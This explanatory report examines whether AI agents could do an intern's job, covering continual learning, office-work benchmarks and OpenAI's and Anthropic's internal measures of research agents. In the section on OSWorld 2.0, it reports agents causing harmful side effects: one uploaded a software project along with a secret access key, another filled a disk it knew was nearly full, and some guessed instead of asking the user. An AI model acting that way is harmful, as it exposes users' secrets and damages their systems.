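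He mentioned LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, as a way to do this. It leaves a matrix of weights *W* as it is and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

If *W* has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they contain about 262,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. A company could therefore store a separate *B* and *A* for each manager.

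On Wednesday night the agent would invent variations on the day's mistake, with cheap and expensive runs and small and large drops, and train on what the manager would have wanted in each case. Inventing varied cases is difficult. Karpathy says that a model asked to think about the same book chapter ten times produces nearly the same thoughts each time, much as ChatGPT tells only about three jokes. Each answer looks fine by itself, but a model that trains on too many of them gets worse. The agent would also have to guess the limits that the manager never mentioned, and it would train itself to repeat any wrong guesses.

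### What the spending on ready-made skills suggests

Six months after his first essay, Patel (2025) made a less direct argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were paying a supply chain of firms to build practice environments that teach models skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that this spending makes sense only if models won't soon learn on the job as people do, since people don't need to rehearse every program they might ever use.

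Patel illustrated this with a dinner conversation. A biologist said that her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thought the reply missed the point, because every laboratory prepares its slides differently and it isn't worth building a separate training pipeline for each small part of one person's job. He argued that employers want a worker who can look at a few slides and then do the task unaided.

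Patel answered two objections. The first is that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than teaching it separately for every customer. He accepted this for common tools such as browsers, but thought people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to one company. The second is that AI companies only need to build an automated AI researcher, which will then solve continual learning. He found it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. He added that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make PowerPoint slides.

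One commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast site pointed out that an article Patel relied on said only that OpenAI had hired some people from Wall Street to produce data, which might just mean that the company wanted to sell a specialised product. Another commenter suggested that practice in enough different environments may teach a model how to learn. Researchers could test this by checking whether models trained in more environments pick up unfamiliar tasks faster without further training.

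The spending is weak evidence about when human-like learning will arrive. A company can reasonably pay for Excel training that earns back its cost within a year, even if it expects the training to be obsolete in three. So the purchases suggest only that the companies didn't expect human-like learning within about a year of late 2025, and hardly anyone was predicting it that soon.

In the same essay, Patel expected some company to release something in 2026 that it would call continual learning, and that would be real progress. But he thought the human level "may take another 5 to 10 years", which, counting from December 2025, means between the end of 2030 and the end of 2035. His earlier date of 2032 falls in the first half of this range, so his estimate had moved slightly later, if at all. He gave no probability for the range, and his list of essays contained nothing newer on 20 May 2026.

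### Tests of agents that keep notes

In 2026, several research groups published tests of how well agents do over a series of related jobs. The largest with results is the *Continual Learning Exam*. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 series of five assignments each, covering 89 occupations. In one series, a chip team uses an old version of a processor design. The agent first works out which later bug fixes affect the team's chips, then investigates a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, tests the security of the result, and writes a notice for customers. Later assignments draw on earlier ones, and the agent has to pass each one to reach the next.

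The researchers tested 17 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. The models' weights stayed fixed, but the agents could keep notes and reusable procedures from one series to the next. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, did best, passing 42.2% of the 600 assignments with one attempt at each. In a separate run, an agent that failed an assignment could see which broad category of requirement it had missed and try once more. Claude Opus 5's pass rate rose to 47.7%. The median improvement across all the combinations was 5.3 percentage points.

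The table shows the second run for Opus 5. The last column is calculated from the published pass rates.

| Assignment | Series in which the agent passed this assignment, out of 120 | Pass rate among the series that got this far |
|---|---|---|
| First | 103 | 86% |
| Second | 68 | 66% |
| Third | 47 | 69% |
| Fourth | 40 | 85% |
| Fifth | 28 | 70% |

Opus 5 finished only 23% of the series. The later assignments had longer checklists, yet the last column doesn't fall steadily. The agent may have benefited from its earlier work, or only the series that suited it may have been left by the fourth assignment. To tell these apart, the researchers would have to run the same agent again with its notes wiped before each series. They describe this comparison but didn't run it, so the scores measure how well agents handle connected work, but not how much they learned from it.

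The marking was also strict. An assignment had about 27 requirements on average, and missing one meant failure, though many managers would accept work with one small omission. An agent that met each requirement 98% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 58% of assignments.

The software around the model made a large difference. With the same six models, agents running in a program called Hermes-Agent passed 28.2% of assignments on average in the second run, while those running in OpenClaw passed 16.8%. The two programs differ in more than how they handle memory, but the size of the gap suggests that better software could improve agents' performance considerably before anyone works out how to make models keep learning by updating their weights.

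Other groups designed their tests to isolate the learning. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) has agents do 100 related tasks in a row, saving and revising procedures as they go, and compares the results with separate attempts at the same tasks. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure of improvement that separates what a system learned from what it could already do. The agents it tested often relied too heavily on whatever they had just seen, or failed to reuse what they knew. Systems built specially to manage memory did worse than agents that simply kept past experience in the context window, which gives some support to the developer who wanted sessions that never end.

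Saved procedures help with some kinds of work. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for agents to write their own instructions, using 20 tasks. Every method beat having no instructions. The gains were clearest on tasks with a fixed routine that agents could reuse, and agents struggled to gain anything on open-ended tasks. Stronger models did not reliably write better instructions, so better models alone may not fix the problem.

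#### An intern's second day

The most literal test is *The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026), which casts agents as corporate interns. In each of 50 scenarios, an agent did two to six office tasks on the first day, such as auditing transactions or attending a meeting. It then received feedback on every step it had missed and wrote notes for itself. On the second day it did the same kinds of task in the same order, with different names, files and figures.

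The notes slightly lowered the agents' average scores, measured as the share of steps completed. GPT-4o's fell from 0.42 to 0.36 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.36 to 0.33. The drop was larger on easy tasks, from 0.61 to 0.50 for GPT-4o, but both models improved by 0.03 or 0.04 on hard tasks. Fu and colleagues found that the agents wrote notes about the particular steps they missed on the first day but often missed different steps on the second. An agent that had done well at first had few notes, and these could mislead it.

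Both models were old by 2026. Chance could also explain part of these small changes, because there were only 50 scenarios and the details were new each day. The result is better evidence of how note-taking goes wrong than of how well current agents take notes.

In a further experiment, people gave GPT-4o hints on a set of hard tasks. Its average score rose from 0.24 to 0.83, compared with a gain of only 0.04 when it learned from its own notes. The hints included much of the planning, so some of the improvement came from people doing part of the job. But the result also shows that the model was far better at following advice than at coming up with its own.

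### Would good notes do for a three-month placement?

An intern's manager usually already knows the advice an agent would need, so she can write it down over the placement instead of leaving the agent to discover it. If she makes five corrections a week for twelve weeks, and each takes 100 tokens including the reason, the file comes to 6,000 tokens, or 0.6% of a million-token context window. The notes fit easily, so their usefulness depends on how often the agent applies the right one.

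Writing notes takes time, but so does training people. Zvi passed on Claude Opus's estimate that people spend one hour learning for every two hours they work, and do slightly less than half of that learning on the job. At that rate, a 480-hour placement would include a little under 120 hours of learning at work. The estimate is little more than a chatbot's guess, but a manager who spends two or three days writing good notes is probably spending no more time than she would on training a person. She can also give the notes to the next agent, or to ten agents at once, whereas a human intern takes most of what she has learned with her when she leaves.

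Greenblatt doubted that learning on the job was the main obstacle for most useful tasks. He pointed out that agents in June 2025 couldn't match what a human programmer does in three hours, usually because they were bad at acting on their own or got confused. He expected AI to make up for slow learning with large amounts of practice and computing power, and to take over AI research before it could learn on the job as efficiently as the best people.

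Patel's programming example is now out of date. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 agents will have a 50% time horizon of years or even decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. The inability to learn wasn't the main obstacle in most jobs when Patel wrote about it, but it will become the main obstacle in more of them if agents' other weaknesses disappear that quickly.

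How much it matters also depends on how long the job lasts. Suppose, with invented figures, that the manager makes five corrections a week and each becomes relevant again once in every later week. By week twelve the agent has 55 earlier corrections to remember. If it applies its notes correctly nine times in ten, it will need five or six reminders that week, which will take her less than half an hour at five minutes each. If it applies them correctly only half the time, she will spend about two and a quarter hours. An agent with notes could therefore be a good summer intern, provided that it applies them correctly most of the time.

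By the last week of a two-year job, there are 515 earlier corrections. Even the agent that applies nine in ten needs about 52 reminders that week, which take more than four hours. As a human employee came to understand what her manager cares about, she would get many new cases right the first time and need fewer and fewer corrections.

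## From tidy tests to office work

In 2025 Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two researchers at Anthropic, told Patel that they expected AI agents to be able to use computers reliably by the end of 2026. According to Patel, they meant an agent that he could simply tell to do his taxes. It would go through his email, Amazon orders and Slack messages, write to everyone who owed him an invoice, and compile the receipts. It would decide which purchases were business expenses, ask him about the doubtful ones, and submit the form to the US tax authority.

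Patel bet against this. He gave even odds that an agent could do a small business's taxes by 2028. He argued that an agent has to work for perhaps two hours before anyone can tell whether it did the job properly, so training takes a lot of computing for each score it produces. Screenshots also take more computing to process than text.

Patel also thought there was too little training data. Language models had the internet's text, but nobody has a comparable stock of recordings of people using software. He quoted the start-up Mechanize, which compared the problem to training GPT-4 on only the text available in 1980. And he expected the methods to take time to work out. Training a model on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers sounds simple in hindsight, yet two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first model trained this way.

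Patel thought computer use in mid-2025 was about where language models were with GPT-2, four years before GPT-4. At the same pace, computer use would reach the GPT-4 stage in 2029, so his estimate of 2028 already allows for somewhat faster progress. He mentions that more researchers and computing power are now available. He expected impressive demonstrations in 2026 and 2027, but no agent that could handle a week-long project.

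Douglas said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025 that he thought computer use was well on track, but that he had expected it to be a little better by then. His forecast for coding was more accurate. He predicted that by about the middle of 2026 agents would do close to a day's work for a junior software engineer, which roughly matches METR's time horizons on software tasks.

### How far computer use has come

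Agents do well on the older tests. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeds at 83.5% of the tasks in a checked version of OSWorld, a test in which agents operate a real desktop computer, but the typical task takes a person about two minutes. In June 2026 XLANG Lab and its collaborators published *OSWorld 2.0*, which has 108 workflows that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours.

One of them, a smaller task similar to the tax return, is to file an expense claim on an old-fashioned company website by following a written guide. The agent extracts the right amount from messy receipts, matches orders in an email account to charges on a bank's website, and finds the employee's details in a previous claim. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent should stop and ask. A language model plays the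 user and answers from a fixed set of facts.

Trained annotators wrote about 90% of the workflows, drawing on their work experience, tutorials and online discussions. Two other people then completed each one to check that it was possible. Programs do most of the scoring, using about 27 checkpoints per workflow. An agent earns a partial score for the checkpoints it meets, and completes the workflow only if it meets the full standard.

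| Model, June 2026 | Workflows completed | Average partial score | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |

Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 have almost the same partial score, but Opus 4.7 finished 40% more workflows. The partial score is therefore a poor guide to how often a user could hand over a job without having to step in. Dividing cost by completion rate gives about $350 per finished workflow for Opus 4.8 and about $200 for GPT-5.5.

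The models did worse on longer workflows. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of those that take a person less than 45 minutes, but no model in that comparison completed any that take longer than 163 minutes. Some office work takes much longer, such as a small business's tax return, which takes a manager a week.

The agents mostly failed because they forgot constraints in the instructions, missed messages that arrived halfway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check the result, rather than because they were clumsy with the mouse. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own mistakes. Patel worried that models had too little experience of screens, but by 2026 they could operate a screen fairly well, and they often avoided it altogether. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to other software. Patel's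 point about feedback has held up better, since keeping track of many facts for hours is hard to practise on short tasks.

Scores rose quickly over the summer. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a partial score of 72.6% for Astra, compared with 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI used an August version of the test and only the workflows that don't need the internet, so these figures aren't directly comparable with June's. OpenAI did not report a completion rate.

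The completion rate could be almost anything from mediocre to fairly good. In June the workflows that Opus 4.8 didn't complete still earned about 43% of their points on average:

0.206 × 100% + 0.794 × 43% ≈ 54.8%.

If Astra's incomplete workflows also averaged 43%, it completed about 52% of the total. If they averaged 60%, it completed only about 32%.

Neither figure amounts to reliable computer use, especially for a job that ends with a submission to the tax authority. Some side effects in June were also alarming. One agent uploaded a software project together with a secret access key. Another noticed that the computer had only 398 megabytes of free space and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, which filled the disk. OpenAI reports that on its internal test of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, the rate of bad outcomes fell from 22% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4% for Astra.

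Douglas and Bricken's forecast will therefore probably fail if "reliable" means that Patel can assign the task and leave the agent unsupervised. An agent that finds most of the receipts and drafts a return for him to correct would require much less improvement on these results. Patel's own forecast of 2028 could still be right. It may even be too late if agents keep improving on long workflows as they did in the summer of 2026.

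### One tax return, five sets of rules

A tax return is well-defined in one sense, because the form and the law are fixed. But most of the work is finding out what happened during the year. That part is unstructured, because nobody has listed the inputs beforehand and some of them depend on other people.

Test designers tend to remove such work because it is hard to grade. The following versions of the job are invented, but the first four follow the rules of real tests.

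- A single prompt lists the year's income and expenses and asks how to treat them, in no more than 700 words.
- A folder contains every receipt the agent needs, and the result is a finished spreadsheet.
- The folder also contains duplicate files and another client's receipts.
- The receipts are spread over an inbox, a bank's website and last year's return, and a corrected invoice arrives while the agent is working.
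- A supplier hasn't sent an invoice at all, and the agent has to keep asking for it until somebody replies.

Only the last version is Patel's. An agent could do very well on the first version and be almost useless on the last, even though both are called preparing a tax return.

### Freelance projects

Freelance work lies somewhere in the middle, because clients write a brief but leave much of the execution to the person they hire. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include product designs, architectural plans, animations, data analysis and games. They took people 28.9 hours on average (median 11.5), and the median price was $200.

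An agent receives the client's brief and the input files. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the page with the current scores, reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators.

When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. Progress then looked slow. On 16 June 2026, *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (Dunham, 2026) reported a best score of 4.17%. Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, told Dunham that agents could do parts of a project but couldn't reliably complete a whole one.

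That was out of date within weeks. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5's score is almost four times the best score in February. On 6 July, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported 16.1% for Fable 5.

Some of this gain came from a better setup. The agents now had up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5, compared with $30 originally. But Opus 4.8 had the same time and software and succeeded on about half as many projects as Fable 5, so the model itself probably accounts for a good part of the increase.

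The examples the Center published are less impressive than the trend. None of the three Fable 5 results would have satisfied a client. One client wanted a 3D model of her engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's version was much better than those from earlier AI models, but its prongs were crude and rounded. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture it had made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures.

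A grader who looks only at the picture would miss this. The Center built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on earlier models. On newer models, it passed far too many projects. It passed 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, while people passed 8.3%, and 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, while people passed 6.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

### Work that experts set for the test

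Scores are much higher on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional deliverables. Experts wrote 1,320 tasks for 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a price quote for a client. In another, the supervisor of a private investigation firm turns two field reports into a report on an insurance claim. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average.

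Other experts compare the AI's result with a human professional's and choose the better one or declare a tie. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that, as of February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of its comparisons and tied another 14%. In the same month, the best agent on the freelance index succeeded on about 4% of projects.

The two tests contain very different kinds of work. The freelance index favours projects that an evaluator can judge by looking or listening, so it is full of 3D models, videos and music. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which language models do best. The agents on the freelance index also had to work on Linux, where Photoshop and some other standard design programs don't run.

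Brand and Burnham also examined APEX-Agents, a test from the recruitment company Mercor. Investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote its 480 tasks, such as working out whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law. The tasks take about two hours each, and the files the agent needs are mixed in with papers from unrelated projects. The best score in February was 30%. The task writers had also used language models to make the tasks harder, so the score doesn't measure the effect of the unrelated papers alone.

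More recent results come from Agents' Last Exam, which has more than 1,000 tasks from experts in 55 professional subfields. Agents use real Windows and Linux software, and graders compare the agents' output files with hidden reference answers (*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, 2026). Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists results for 122 public tasks and includes models from autumn 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest pass rate at 45.9%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra at 42.6%.

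OpenAI reports 59.3% for Astra under the same test name, without a version number. The 17-point gap is larger than the gap between most of the leading models, so the names of the test and the model aren't enough to identify a result.

### Surges or a rising tide

People planning careers and companies planning to hire interns would like to know how much warning to expect. METR's curves for software tasks are steep, so as the time horizon grows, an agent can go within a few years from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding. MIT FutureTech's notice *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2 April 2026) pointed out that workers could be caught off guard if the whole economy followed this pattern.

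The research behind the notice is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026, revised in July). The paper contrasts sudden surges, or "crashing waves", with gradual improvement across all kinds of tasks at once, or "rising tides".

The researchers started with the US government's list of tasks in each occupation. GPT-4 picked out the tasks where a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. The researchers turned 6,648 of these into 12,078 specific assignments and had five language models from a pool of 41 answer each one. People with experience of the job then rated more than 60,000 answers from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or higher meant they thought a manager would accept the answer without edits.

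Across all the models, 60% of answers scored at least 7. About 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. Success varied little between occupations, from 49.8% in legal work to 69% in installation and repair (counting only the parts of that work a language model can address).

To see how success depends on length, they used the same kind of curve as METR:

*p* = σ(*α* + *β* × log₁₀ *T*), where σ is the same function as in METR's formula.

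*T* is the time a person needs and *p* the chance that the answer is acceptable. *α* sets the general level of success, and *β* sets how quickly it falls as tasks get longer. Mertens and colleagues found a *β* of −0.27, compared with −1.08 when they fitted METR's data. If a model succeeds at 60% of tasks of some length, it would succeed at about 53% of tasks ten times as long with a *β* of −0.27, but only 34% with a *β* of −1.08.

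Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks. On tasks that take a person about 1.5 hours, the success rate of the best models rose from 60% in spring 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If progress continues at that pace, the researchers expect success rates of 88–97% by 2030, depending on task length, or 85–96% if success means an answer at least as good as an average worker's.

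The bracket in the formula is the log-odds of success, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). Going from 60% to 70% in five quarters raises it by 0.44, or about 0.35 a year. Five more years at that rate take a 70% success rate to about 93%. Because the last few failures disappear slowly on such a curve, the researchers don't expect near-perfect results at an average worker's standard until about 2035. They consider all these projections fast scenarios, because computing power may not keep growing as it has.

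They also calculate that the length of task a model can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. The doubling is this fast mostly because the curve is flat. Making a task twice as long lowers the success rate by only about two percentage points, so a small improvement is enough to double the length. The researchers prefer to measure progress by success rates. No model in the study reached an 80% success rate on tasks longer than about five minutes.

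#### How far the tide reaches

The study's assignments were as tidy as any in this section. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, and the researchers asked for no more than 700 words. The models didn't have to open files, use other software or talk to anyone.

This may explain part of the flat curve. A person might spend ten hours on a report, eight of them finding the figures. If the prompt supplies the figures, the model has only the other two hours of work to do, but the task is still recorded as ten hours. Mertens and colleagues doubt that ordinary mistakes in the recorded times could explain the difference from METR's results, since people would typically have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5. They think the more likely reason is that METR's tasks have definite right answers, while much office work doesn't.

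The freelance index supports them on one point, that outside software, tasks that take people longer aren't necessarily harder for an AI. The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on longer projects, and if anything slightly better. The agents failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art projects that would have taken a person hours.

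But scores on the index rose much faster. Between February and July 2026 the best score went from 4.17% to 15.8%, an increase of 1.46 in log-odds, which would take about four years at the rate in the MIT study. The change in working conditions exaggerates the increase, and the index covers unusual work. Still, the MIT data end in the third quarter of 2025, before the sudden improvement in coding agents that winter, and they measure single answers from models rather than the work of agents with tools. Written answers can improve gradually while what agents can finish jumps, so an employer who had watched only the answers would have had little warning of the jump.

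### Why the scores conflict

| Test | Who set the tasks | Time for a person | Who judged | Best result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly freelancers, from past projects | 29 hours (mean) | People, against a freelancer's work | 15.8% | July 2026 |
| GDPval | Experts in 44 occupations | 7 hours (mean) | Experts, against a professional's work | 74%, with ties | February 2026 |
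| APEX-Agents | Bankers, consultants and lawyers | 2 hours (mean) | A language model with a checklist | 30% | February 2026 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Mostly trained annotators | 1.6 hours (median) | Mostly programs | 20.6% completed | June 2026 |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Experts in 55 subfields | Not stated | Programs and AI judges | 45.9% | Autumn 2026 |
| MIT study | Researchers, from official job descriptions | Mostly 1–10 hours | People with experience of the job | 70% on 1.5-hour tasks | Third quarter of 2025 |

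The dates explain some of the disagreement, since a score can now change by a factor of two or more in a few months. The pass mark matters at least as much, and the next table compares a lenient and a strict pass mark for the same work.

| Test and model | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% (partial score) | 20.6% (completed) |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon | 77.4% (score) | 45.9% (passed) |
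| Remote Labor Index, Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.8% (automated judge) | 8.3% (human judges) |
| GDPval, GPT-5.2 Pro | 74% (wins and ties) | 60% (wins) |
| MIT study, all models | 60% (acceptable without edits) | 27% (better than an average worker) |

In most of these cases, the strict figure is about half the lenient one or less. Someone could accurately quote the middle column to argue that agents are nearly ready for office work, or the last column to argue that they aren't.

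Neither column is always the right one to use. Work that earns a partial score of 55% may save a manager time if she can see what is missing, but it is worthless if she has to redo the work to find out. A "better than average" standard is stricter than the one most employers apply to their workers.

Complete instructions probably raise the scores, though nobody in these studies ran the same tasks with and without them. Brand and Burnham note that GDPval and the freelance index both give the agent exactly what it needs. An office worker has to find the relevant file among hundreds and know the company's policies without anyone mentioning them. Brand and Burnham consider the benchmarks' setup more realistic for freelancers, who come to a project with little background.

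Most of these tests also allow only one submission, which can make agents look worse than they are. A jeweller's client who disliked the rounded prongs would normally ask for another version, but on the freelance index the project fails. Human freelancers get better partly because clients answer questions and comment on drafts. The index compares an agent's first attempt at the brief with finished human work that already reflects any exchanges the freelancer had with the client.

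### What an intern's assignments share with these tests

Some of an intern's assignments are tidy, such as summarising three attached reports or turning a spreadsheet into slides. GDPval and the MIT study are reasonable guides to these tasks, and agents of late 2025 already did many of them acceptably. Interns also tend to work with text and spreadsheets rather than 3D animation, so the freelance index's 15.8% is too low for most offices.

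The standard of comparison is also too high. The freelancers behind the index had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork, and few interns could match them. The MIT study counted an answer as a failure if it needed any edits, even if it was useful. Managers expect to edit an intern's drafts, so an agent that fails by that rule could still be good enough for an intern's job. Sehwag similarly advised companies that a half-hour task might take ten minutes with an agent's help, provided that a person reviews the result.

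In other ways, the tests are too easy. An intern's instructions usually leave things out, sometimes because the manager hasn't decided what she wants. The files may be in several places and contradict each other, and the person who could explain why may be away. Brand and Burnham think that even perfect scores on the tests they examined would leave people to plan, delegate and check the work, much as programmers now do with coding agents. The freelance index left out projects that need direct contact with the client, which excludes much of what interns do.

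OSWorld 2.0 comes closest to these conditions, but only six of its 108 workflows test whether the agent asks the user questions when it should, and only ten change while the agent is working. Opus 4.7 earned 52% of the points on the first group, and GPT-5.5 earned 43%. Both earned about 45% on the second. These results are close to the models' overall partial scores, so asking questions and noticing changes weren't much harder for them than the rest of the work, though six workflows are far too few to be sure.

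OpenAI says Astra is better at this than its predecessors. It says the model fills in routine gaps from the context, asks a question when the answer could change the outcome, and works on other parts of the job while it waits. That is how a good intern behaves. OpenAI supports the claim with examples it chose itself, so it is hard to know how often Astra does this.

Guessing matters more than its share of the test suggests, because one wrong guess can spoil otherwise excellent work. If an assignment leaves out three facts and an agent guesses each correctly 80% of the time, it gets all three right only 51% of the time. An intern could ask about all three instead, which would take six minutes at two minutes per question.

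## The research intern inside AI companies

AI companies have evidence that no test provides, because their own researchers give agents real assignments all day and see the results. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it aimed to build a research intern, and a full automated researcher by March 2028. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said then that the proposed system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. In September 2026, OpenAI declared that it had met the first goal.

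Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade itself. That doesn't make the claim wrong, but OpenAI doesn't say which measurement determined that it had met the goal, or what result would have meant that it had missed it. Each measurement therefore needs to be examined separately.

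### What OpenAI measured

Until June 2026, OpenAI's research staff worked more hours in total than their agents did. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this equals 24.8 hours of agent time per human workday, including time from agents that run in parallel and agents that other agents start. Three agents that spend a workday hunting for one bug without finding it still add three agent-workdays to the total.

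The figure therefore measures effort rather than results. In a July note on measuring AI research, METR (2026) similarly separates AI's contribution to research inputs from the resulting progress in capabilities. OpenAI has since reused the 3.1 figure in an article about how much more work businesses can now afford to do, though the figure shows only how much work the company's agents attempted.

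Spending has the same limitation. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. The 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day. Researchers probably wouldn't use agents this much if they got nothing from them, but these are list prices, and a researcher who doesn't pay the bill has little reason to stop an agent that is wasting money. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and the people who build its infrastructure.

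In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The number rose along with the use of Codex, but OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew significantly. Researchers with more chips can run more experiments even without agents, so the rise doesn't show how much the agents contributed.

A less prominent finding is more informative about interns. Agents seem to have taken over technical help that colleagues used to give, which the spending figures alone can't establish. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. In January agents mostly wrote code. By August they did more of everything, and their work on technical help and on monitoring training runs had grown notably. Several teams held office hours for researchers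 whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main channel for technical questions also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the traffic.

#### Success and help

The measurement closest to the definition of a research intern is how often agents succeed at tasks of different lengths. OpenAI had an AI system review the sessions, estimate how long each task would take a person, and judge whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July for several task lengths. The analysis leaves out sessions whose outcome the system couldn't determine. If 50 out of 100 sessions succeeded, 20 failed and 30 were uncertain, the published success rate would be 71%, but the true rate could be anything from 50% to 80%.

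Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. They may avoid giving agents tasks that look hopeless, which raises the success rate. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder tasks, which lowers the rate again, so it can stay stable even when agents are making real progress.

Someone had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, so the agents finished fewer than half of all tasks of that length without help, whatever their overall success rate. OpenAI's written account doesn't include a success rate for tasks that take a few days.

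In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam looked only at tasks that agents finished without human help. Agents succeeded 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimated that the longest tasks they could do with 80% success would take a person roughly 15 minutes, both in July and over the first seven months of the year. Using a rule of thumb from Epoch AI, Naam estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol should manage tasks of about four hours on METR's kind of task, 16 times as long as he found inside OpenAI.

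Naam accepts that the two sets of tasks differ but still finds the gap remarkable. But an intervention doesn't prove that the agent would have failed. The researcher may have changed her mind, or seen a partial result that suggested a better experiment. Interns also get help, and OpenAI's definition allows for human direction. Suppose agents complete 70 out of 100 long tasks, 40 of them after a correction. Their success rate is 30% on Naam's measure and 70% on OpenAI's. The 70% figure is fairer for an intern if a correction takes five minutes, but if it takes two hours, the 30% figure is closer to what the researcher would care about. OpenAI doesn't report how long the interventions took.

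Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information before the September announcement that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. This is close to Karpathy's test, which is whether one would prefer the agent to a person. The publication added that human internships at OpenAI were likely to be scarce. Brown has an obvious interest in the product, but he is also familiar with both the work and human interns. Preferring the agent for most tasks does not mean he would want it for the whole internship.

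### How Anthropic has asked the same question

Anthropic's safety policy used to include a threshold for models that could automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, a role very close to an intern's. To help judge whether a new model had reached it, the company surveyed its staff and published the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. In one survey, heavy users of Claude also estimated how much it increased their output. The median answer was a doubling and the mean was more than a tripling, so a few people must have given very high figures.

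In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic relied partly on such a survey, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR had concerns about the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and had found in earlier research that people are poorly calibrated when they answer questions like these. In an updated version of the review, METR noted that outsiders couldn't check much of the rest of Anthropic's case because it depended on unpublished internal tests and monitoring.

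Later polls gave much higher numbers. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much, according to gentic.news. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

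Infobae reports that METR considered the October polls very weak evidence because people answered informally on Slack without much thought, and because one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. The polls are also a poor measure of the old threshold, because a researcher who chose every task for a tool and discarded its bad results could become 12 times as productive with it, even if the tool could never hold a junior job.

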